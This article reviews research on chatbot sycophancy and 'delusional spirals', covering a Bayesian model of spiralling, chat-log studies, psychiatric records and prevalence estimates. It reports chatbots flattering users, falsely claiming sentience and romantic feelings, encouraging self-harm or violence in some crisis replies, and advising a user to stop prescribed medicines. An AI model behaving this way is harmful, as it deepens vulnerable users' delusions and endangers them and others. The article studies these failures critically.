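Most published figures for recent models come from the companies that make them. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, gives several company claims and one independent comparison. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Anthropic's results from Petri 2.0, its automated behaviour audit.

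| Model | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Share of replies that OpenAI counted as sycophantic | Under 6%, down from 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's rate for relationship guidance | Half that of Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Petri score from 1 to 10, combining frequency and severity | Similar to earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 |
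| Eleven models, including GPT-5 | Replies to personal situations from Reddit, compared with people's replies | Nearly 50% more sycophantic than people |

These numbers can't be put in one ranking because each percentage depends on which prompts the company chose and what it counted as sycophantic, and a Petri score isn't a percentage. Opus 4.7 improved greatly in relationship guidance but scored about the same as its predecessors in the general audit, and Anthropic's expert testers still found that it gave in to pushback. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon ran the Reddit comparison independently, which is an advantage, but strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a good adviser.

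Lower sycophancy can also have a drawback. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6 but raises a concern about "wet blanket" responses. A model that objects to everything would score very well on a test that only counts agreement with false claims.

Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude and found that sycophancy was most common when people asked for relationship advice. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic then halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. Myra Cheng, who led the Reddit comparison, explains that a model can't identify which parts of a user's account are mistaken. Better training could still teach it to ask questions or mention other explanations.

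## How a belief escalates within one long conversation

A single agreeable reply changes a belief only a little. But the person's next message reflects that change, and the chatbot then agrees with the new message. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this process alone can produce a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief that the chatbot affirms. The simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating on new evidence, so careless thinking can't explain any delusion she develops.

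### One round of the model

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous (H = 0) or safe (H = 1). In the model, as in reality, they are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that worry in 30% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. Each is alarming with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous.
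3. The bot reports one of them. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The simulated user starts undecided, at 50% confidence in the falsehood. Each sycophantic reply only supports her latest statement, and the bot doesn't aim to convince her of anything. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, a level at which someone might cancel a vaccination appointment.

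### Twelve confirmations

The first simulated user is naive, meaning that she takes every report to be a random and truthful sample of the evidence. The odds that vaccines are dangerous are the probability that they are dangerous divided by the probability that they are safe. When she hears an alarming report, Bayes' rule gives:

new odds = old odds × (3/5)/(2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A reassuring report multiplies the odds by 2/3, which cancels one alarming report. Her belief therefore depends only on how many more alarming reports than reassuring ones she has heard. If she starts undecided and the difference is n, her odds are 1.5ⁿ. The 99% threshold corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. She passes it when n reaches 12, which gives odds of about 130 to 1, up from about 86 to 1 at 11.

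With an impartial bot (π = 0), only 40% of reports are alarming, and her odds tend to fall. In the model, fewer than 0.8% of users ever receive twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones. If the bot always replies sycophantically and can invent evidence, the chance that its next report is alarming equals the probability she currently assigns to vaccines being dangerous. Half of these users become 99% confident of the falsehood and the other half become just as sure of the truth, though neither group has learned anything about vaccines. The opinion a user happens to state first affects the outcome, and she ends up on that side about 74% of the time.

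Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that leading chatbots reply sycophantically 50–70% of the time. If 60% of replies are sycophantic, the rules of their model imply a spiral in about 36% of conversations. In their simulations, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Invented evidence could cause these spirals without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that makes claims at random, whatever the user says. This bot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. When every reply is invented, the calculated spiral rate is about 23% for random claims and 50% for sycophantic ones.

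### A bot that says only true things

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to true reports. This "factual" sycophant can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it gives an alarming report whenever at least one piece is alarming, which has probability 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. If she says that they are safe, it gives an alarming report only when both pieces are alarming, which has probability (2/5)² = 0.16. Let p be her belief that vaccines are dangerous. The probability that the next report supports the falsehood is then:

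0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This formula and the table below are arithmetic from the model's rules, for a naive user and a bot that always replies sycophantically.

| Net alarming reports so far | Belief in the falsehood | Chance that a factual bot's next report supports it | Same chance for a fabricating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 77% |
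| 6 | 92% | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% | 99% |

An undecided user hears alarming reports 40% of the time, the same rate as from an impartial bot, so most users drift towards the truth. But once p, her confidence in the false claim, passes about 0.71, the bot is more likely to give her an alarming report than a reassuring one. A user who happens to hear three more alarming reports than reassuring ones is past that point, and from then on the bot's reports, though true, are more likely to mislead her than to correct her. About 15% of users reach 99% confidence in the false claim this way.

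In the simulations, restricting the bot to true reports reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. Spirals were again significantly more common than with the impartial bot at π = 0.1.

Unlike the user in the model, who voices both opinions, Nora voiced only the suspicion that her friend was avoiding her. A user who voiced only one opinion to the factual sycophant would hear support for it 64% of the time from the first round, however weakly she believed it. She would gain an average of 0.28 net confirmations per round, and her confidence would pass 99% after about 43 rounds.

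The starting belief matters just as much. If a user begins 77% sure of the truth instead of undecided, even the bot that always replies sycophantically and invents evidence leads her to believe the falsehood less than 3% of the time. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern. But one of the beliefs they want to explain is a man's conviction that he was trapped in a false universe, and few people start out undecided about that. The model explains how an undecided user becomes certain much better than it explains how someone first comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

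### Users who expect flattery

Another simulated user is informed, meaning she knows how the bot chooses its reports and that it may be sycophantic, but not how often. At the start she considers every value of π equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about π and vaccines together.

| User | Bot | Values of π with significantly more spirals than π = 0 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
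| Naive | Fabricating | 0.1 and above | Rises to 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | 0.1 and above | Rises with π, but less steeply |
| Informed | Fabricating | 0.1 to 0.5 | Falls from about π = 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | 0.2 and above | Rises with π, but stays below the naive user's rate |

Knowing about sycophancy helps in both cases. When the bot is very sycophantic, its replies follow her opinions so closely that she notices, stops relying on them, and her confidence stays near 50%. When it is less sycophantic, she gives its replies some weight and usually learns the truth, though an unlucky run of replies can still mislead her.

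The factual bot misleads informed users more often than the fabricating bot does, but the opposite is true for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect statistically when a bot selects true reports than when it invents them. Random invention is also hard to detect because it doesn't follow what the user says. When at least 80% of replies were invented, random claims no longer caused fewer spirals among informed users than sycophantic claims did.

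### Is the deluded user an ideal Bayesian?

The naive user is an ideal Bayesian, as the paper's title puts it, only in the narrow sense that she calculates correctly. She starts from the false assumption that nobody selects the reports for her. Someone who knew that the bot picked its evidence to please her would not multiply her odds by 1.5 each time. Misplaced trust can therefore lead to spiral rates of up to 50%, even when the reasoning that follows is perfect.

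The informed user fits the title better, and there is a strict limit on how often she can spiral. Imagine 19,800 conversations, with vaccines dangerous in half of them and safe in the other half, and with the bots' values of π spread as evenly as she expects. Her model of the situation is then accurate, so whenever she reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she must be right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can be right in at most 9,900 conversations, because vaccines are dangerous in only that many. She can therefore be wrong in at most 100 of the 9,900 conversations in which vaccines are safe:

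P(reaches 99% | safe) ≤ (0.01/0.99) × P(reaches 99% | dangerous) ≤ 1/99

That is about 1%, and it holds for both fabricating and factual bots. The limit applies to her average rate over all values of π, so she can exceed it at some values if she stays below it at others. The simulation results are consistent with this limit. The informed users' rates are much lower than the naive users', and Chandra and colleagues plot the two on separate scales. They describe some of the remaining effects as small increases over the impartial bot.

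They compare the informed user to the judge in "Bayesian persuasion", a result that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who designs the investigation cleverly can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Half of the people convicted are guilty, as the judge's 50% standard requires, and a manipulator could achieve far less against a 99% standard.

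The title is therefore literally correct, since sycophancy does raise the informed user's risk at particular values of π. But averaged over π, she spirals at most about 1% of the time, the limit set by her 99% standard of confidence. That rate can still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The limit also holds only if her expectations match the bots she meets. If every bot had a value of π at which she is unusually vulnerable, her actual rate could stay above 1%.

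I think the naive user better represents people in real conversations, because hardly anyone works out how a chatbot selects what it mentions. If so, beliefs escalate because of what people assume about their source, which a warning could partly change, rather than because of an inescapable weakness of rational thought.

### The chatbot's growing context

The bot in this model has no memory. Its reply in round 90 depends on the user's latest message and on fresh evidence, just as in round 1. A real chatbot's context grows with every message, and this can change the views the chatbot expresses.

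*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured such changes by asking a language model a question, giving it a task that filled its context, and asking the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the same topics on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

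| Model | Debate | Persuasion with relevant facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Web research had less effect than reading, perhaps because the research program kept only short excerpts and summaries. Geng and colleagues also had the models do tasks in which each available action implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases. In longer persuasion tests, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Only asking a chatbot for its opinion could therefore miss much of the later change.

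Specific facts don't seem to explain why reading changes a model's positions. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each question, with no consistent effect. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were hidden. The researchers attribute the change to the overall framing of the material. If long conversations work the same way, a user's story could affect a chatbot's replies on points the two never discussed.

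But the debating partner in these experiments was another language model instructed to argue a side, and a human user who keeps talking may have less effect. Geng and colleagues also measured the change immediately afterwards, so it's unclear how long it lasts. If a chatbot's position moves towards the user's over a conversation, then in the model of Chandra and colleagues this would correspond to sycophancy (π) rising from round to round. The bot would then be most sycophantic when the user was surest.

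### Mirroring and personal detail

*Characterizing the spiral*, a review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), proposes that sycophancy in chatbots combines with linguistic alignment and hyperpersonalised generation in an "amplification spiral". Linguistic alignment is the tendency to adopt the user's wording and style. Hyperpersonalised generation means producing new content around the user's own history and ideas.

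Augustin and colleagues discuss a study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The chatbot adapted to the user's style mostly in response to the first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's style gradually. Irrelevant words in a prompt can also affect the content of a reply. As an example, Augustin and colleagues cite researchers who asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow. It answered that he was a school bus driver.

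A chatbot can reinforce a user's belief by generating material tailored to that user. It can keep producing theories for as long as the user asks, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or irritated. In one reported case, a chatbot told a man that a receipt for Chinese food contained references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a common pattern in which chatbots rephrase what users say, extend it and tell them it has grand implications.

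Replies that only paraphrase the user are a problem that the model of Chandra and colleagues leaves out. In their model, every factual report contains some evidence from the outside world, even if the bot selected it to please the user. A paraphrase of the user's words contains none, so a careful reasoner wouldn't change her odds. A user who mistakes it for independent confirmation may still multiply her odds by 1.5 each time, and twelve paraphrases would then shift them as much as twelve pieces of evidence. Mirroring could make this mistake more likely if it builds rapport and trust, as it does in conversations between people.

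Augustin and colleagues present the amplification spiral as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and say that nobody knows whether closer linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely. They also distinguish cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing psychiatric illness from cases in which symptoms appear in a previously healthy person. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence, a bias known as jumping to conclusions. In the model, such a person might triple the odds after each confirmation instead of multiplying them by 1.5, and five net confirmations would then be enough to pass 99%. In people without such an illness, ordinary confirmation bias or susceptibility to social influence may matter more.

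### Influence in both directions

*Technological folie à deux* combines the user's biases and the chatbot's adaptation in one account, called bidirectional belief amplification. The paper tested this account on 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by asking whether colleagues had deliberately not invited them to lunch. A second copy of the model played the chatbot in one of six styles, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

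Paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next message, with a regression coefficient of 0.374. The coefficient from user to chatbot was 0.450. Both estimates control for paranoia in each side's own earlier messages and for differences between user-chatbot pairs, so the relationship is more than two separate trends rising together.

But GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides of the conversation and scored the result. The experiment shows that this model readily picks up paranoia from the text it is given, whichever side it is writing. It can't show much about how people think, as the authors acknowledge. A real user might phone a colleague, or remember partway through that the lunch was only for the sales team.

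The comparison with *folie à deux* is also contested, though the feedback mechanism doesn't depend on that psychiatric label. In the classic account, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who doesn't have psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying this to chatbots casts the AI as the psychotic partner, although it has no mind, and concludes that the phrase may be more figurative than accurate. The latest diagnostic manuals no longer list folie à deux as a separate disorder. *Technological folie à deux* says it uses words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for the role they play, but the metaphor can still mislead about where a delusion starts. In the simulations, as in Nora's case, the user brought the first suspicion.

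### From one conversation to a population

These accounts all concern one person and one chatbot, whereas the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues concerns the slower loop through training. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or disappear. Their model includes double counting, and the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model makes a similar mistake by treating reports chosen to match her opinion as a random sample.

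But the two loops affect groups differently. A sycophantic chatbot that agrees with each person separately drives some users towards the truth and others towards the falsehood, so their opinions move apart. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The simulated people held views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, read everyone's views and sent back a summary, and everyone then revised their own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, opinions began in two clusters, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone held almost the same view.

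Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts from outside, so the simulation left out much of what might interrupt the process. Some of the simulated people also moved to more hedged positions during the discussion, and how often this happened depended on the language model.

Real chatbots could produce both effects, agreeing with each user within a conversation while later versions learn from all users. Neither paper models the two together. Qiu and colleagues expect that tailoring models to individuals would only replace one shared echo chamber with many small ones.

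The study of real conversation logs mentioned earlier also examined the most active 1% of users separately. In all six estimates, the ideas in each user's messages became less varied after new model versions came out, but only two estimates were statistically significant. The study suggests testing the cause directly with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users, much like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X.

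## What records of delusional spirals show

Simulated users can show that a delusional spiral is possible, but we need records of real conversations to see how one unfolds. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages but the mean is about 82, so some must be extremely long.

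The team found some participants through an online survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community, or through journalists who had already investigated their stories. Allan Brooks, who had spent weeks wrongly convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, helped with introductions.

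Moore and colleagues left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. Every remaining log therefore contains delusional thinking, so the study can't show how many chatbot users go through a spiral. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Nine logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Four people felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt someone was watching them. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character.

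### How the researchers coded the messages

The team defined 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm needed at least 9.

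The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Half were messages that the model had flagged and half were random, and three people judged each one without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.566, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the people was only slightly higher, at 0.613, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the codes, which call for judgement. The model did far worse than its average when judging whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, with a kappa of 0.08, barely better than chance.

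Two researchers separately checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so more than a third of the flags for violence were false. This check couldn't find messages the model had missed.

### What the users and the chatbots wrote

Chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages, from either side, showed signs of delusion. (The preprint also gives a figure above 80% for sycophancy, but the authors' summary of the published paper uses 70%.)

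Both categories are broader than they sound. One of the six codes for sycophancy is a reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show that it has understood. These made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, and therapists often use them too. The 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed historic or cosmic importance to the user or the user's ideas are harder to defend. For example, a chatbot might compare a remark to the kind of idea that becomes worth billions of dollars. The 45% for delusion also includes any talk of awakening or emergence. The model classified a smaller share of users' messages, 15.5%, as showing delusional thinking, while 21.2% of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient.

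All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. Their fear that a company would erase this personality seemed to contribute to further delusions about AI developers.

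### Which messages come before long conversations

Moore and colleagues also measured how many messages followed each message in a conversation, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. False claims about the chatbot's abilities also predicted longer conversations, but the model applied the code for these claims unreliably.

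A chatbot's declarations of love might keep people talking. Equally, people who are already deeply attached may write more and also prompt more declarations. The study mentions both explanations but can't separate them. The difference matters for developers because removing such messages would shorten conversations only if the messages prolong them.

### Responses to suicidal and violent statements

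One participant died by suicide, and many others discussed harming themselves or someone else. After the 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Chatbots responded worse to violent thoughts. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages expressing such thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated it after 33.3%. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and presented revenge as an option if he still wanted it afterwards.

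These messages come from at most 19 people, so a few conversations could change the percentages considerably. But a reply that encourages someone in crisis is serious even if it is rare. Many participants went through more than one crisis while using the chatbot, so Moore and colleagues doubt that giving people a helpline number is enough for everyone.

### What people say afterwards

Chat logs show what people typed, but seldom how they came to trust the chatbot or what they did next. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks, such as creative work, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. They developed complex technical projects or sweeping theories with a chatbot that praised the work. Some came to see the chatbot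 as an intellectual authority, and several believed it was alive.

Some then acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or trying to obtain patents. They also lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, describes people who rejected their families' concerns. Looking back, one participant said, "I was just wrong". Another planned to keep using chatbots because they were too useful for work to give up.

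The participants came from an online community of people with similar experiences, so they may have influenced one another's accounts. They may also overlap with the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, since Moore and colleagues mention interviewing many of those people. The interviews are most useful for showing how ordinary the beginning of a spiral can be.

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, also began with ordinary work. He told Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before asking it about the theory that reality is a simulation. Within days he was convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite this belief as one that their model of sycophancy should explain. Torres and his mother said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. But he was upset after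 a breakup, and he told Hill that the chatbot had advised him to stop taking prescribed medicines and take more ketamine. If he followed that advice, the change in drugs could have deepened the spiral, which had already begun.

### Psychiatric records

Clinical notes can include people who would never join a support group. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. These terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors agreed that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 of them. Eleven of the 38 cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The assessors also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, for instance to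 understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 doesn't give a rate of harm, because staff didn't systematically ask patients about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used one. Mentions rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, told Aarhus University that part of the increase probably comes from greater awareness among staff. He also thinks many cases remain undetected.

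*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 preprint from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covered only patients with psychosis. A search of the hospital's records from December 2022 to April 2026 found 73 such patients whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with an AI, and 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The raters judged that AI had amplified an existing problem in 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis.

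A clinician who has the chat log can see how the chatbot reinforced the delusion. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes a young woman who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Hours after it told her that she wasn't crazy, she was in a psychiatric hospital. A search of the log for places where the chatbot contradicted her would have found the first statement, but that statement did little to offset the encouragement.

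### How common this is

Estimates of how many people are affected measure different things. The table compares figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025); *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues; and an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), reported in the Hindustan Times article.

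| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | The same | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | The same | 0.15% |
| Sharma, McCain and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |
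| Sharma, McCain and colleagues | Conversations with signs that this distortion had happened | The same | 0.048% |
| APA survey | Psychologists reporting patients with distorted thinking or delusions | More than 1,200 psychologists | 15% |
| APA survey | Psychologists reporting patients who depended on a chatbot | The same | 36% |

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 560,000 of roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes signs from any cause, and many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT. It could easily be too high, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, it would report 0.07% even if the true rate were 0.02%.

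OpenAI's published figure could also miss many delusional spirals. It covers only psychosis and mania, and OpenAI describes isolated delusions as a less severe sign. Someone who works, sleeps and talks normally but believes in a false scientific breakthrough might not count.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models rated each conversation and summarised groups of similar ones. The "severe" rating covers chatbots that present invented information as well as those that confirm a delusion. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rate of "severe" ratings is small, so confusing "moderate" with "severe" could change it a lot.

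The share of conversations flagged in a study like this can also differ from the share of people affected, because one person in a long spiral could account for many of those conversations. The 19 users in the Stanford logs averaged about 250 conversations each. The researchers expect the 0.048% to be too low, because someone who regrets acting on a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

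In the study, chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs by endorsing what they already believed, and less often by inventing facts. The most common subject was what other people think or feel, which is the kind of question Nora asked about her friend. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew over the exchange while users sought confirmation and built on it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also looked for two other problems, users handing the AI their moral judgements and users handing it decisions that depend on their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% in software development, which makes up about 40% of use. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice would therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it ran the same model. In a separate set of conversations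 that users had rated, the flagged ones received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Flagged conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. This is only weak evidence against value drift, because they saw each conversation in isolation and people rarely state their values in full. They did find people who sent messages the chatbot had written and later expressed regret, using phrases like "it wasn't me".

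The 15% in the APA survey is a share of psychologists, not of patients, so a psychologist with one affected patient counts the same as one with ten. If each psychologist saw 40 patients, and those who reported delusions had one such patient each, the rate among patients would be below 0.4%. Patients in therapy also differ from most chatbot users. The survey shows that a substantial minority of psychologists have seen delusions of this kind in their patients, and that 68% had patients who felt validated by a chatbot, which may be good or bad for them.

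### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

The chat logs come only from people who were harmed, with none from heavy users who stayed well. If those users receive just as much flattery and hear just as often that a chatbot is sentient, something else must explain why these 19 people became deluded. If they receive much less, that would point towards the chatbot. The statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to these logs also lacks this comparison.

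Some users may also have been ill before the spiral began. The Danish patients were all receiving psychiatric care, and Moore, in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), says the risk falls on "a user who is primed for delusion". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that a chatbot reinforced a patient's delusions. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting influences on the patient's condition and not the main cause.

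Heavy chatbot use could itself be a symptom. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps little, talks constantly and makes many plans, and a chatbot will answer at any hour. If so, thousands of messages would appear just before the hospital admission even if they had no effect. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. In messages that began three months earlier, a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a low fever and a racing heart, after a week of cold symptoms, fluctuating confusion and no sleep. The chatbot may have supplied the content of her delusions while something else caused the psychosis.

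*Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, also argues that if chatbot conversations could cause psychosis in previously well people, clinics should be seeing far more cases, because so many people use chatbots. This argument counts against a large effect on ordinary users but is weaker against a small one, because a risk of one in 100,000 would still mean 8,000 people among 800 million users, spread so thinly around the world that few hospitals would notice.

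The main evidence that chatbots help cause delusions comes from people like Torres, who reported a sudden break with reality and no relevant history. In the Vanderbilt records, 60.7% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. That difference would be surprising if chatbots only reflected long-standing illness. But first episodes usually occur in young people, who may also use chatbots more. According to the preprint, most of its cases date from after the release of the more sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use was growing anyway then.

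Sudden onset also has a possible explanation that predates chatbots. Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many of the reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear abruptly, often without an apparent trigger, and clear up within weeks. If they're right, a healthy history followed by a quick breakdown and recovery wouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot contributed.

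Most researchers therefore favour some kind of interaction between the user and the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This fits the available cases well, but if researchers decide that anyone who becomes deluded must have been vulnerable, no case could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to measure vulnerability before the heavy use begins.

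Chatbots would still pose a serious risk if they only amplified an existing vulnerability. Bereavement and lack of sleep can also push a vulnerable person into psychosis, and doctors take them seriously even though most people cope. For a patient already losing touch with reality, a chatbot that confirms each new suspicion could turn a worrying week into a hospital admission. The records make this plausible for a good number of people, but they don't establish that a chatbot can produce lasting psychosis in someone with no unusual risk.

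### What to call it

"AI psychosis" is the usual name in the press, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that the similar term "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler object that the label groups people by what their delusions are about. Someone can believe the neighbours are spying on them because of schizophrenia or because of Alzheimer's disease, and these need different treatment. Delusions about machines are old. One of the earliest records of what may have been schizophrenia, from 1810, described James Tilly Matthews, who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

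Some definitions are broad enough to include a person whose anxiety and insomnia get worse after long chats. Others could classify an unusual belief or a romantic relationship with a chatbot as an illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who report a "spiritual awakening" that can be profoundly destabilising but doesn't count as mental illness. A frightening name might also discourage such people from telling a doctor or a friend. For reasons like these, Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

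Nielsen and Osler concede that the dramatic name is politically useful because it draws attention to companies that release persuasive products with little regulation. Another problem with the term "AI-induced psychosis" is that it assumes AI is the cause, which is disputed. They compare it to "job loss psychosis".

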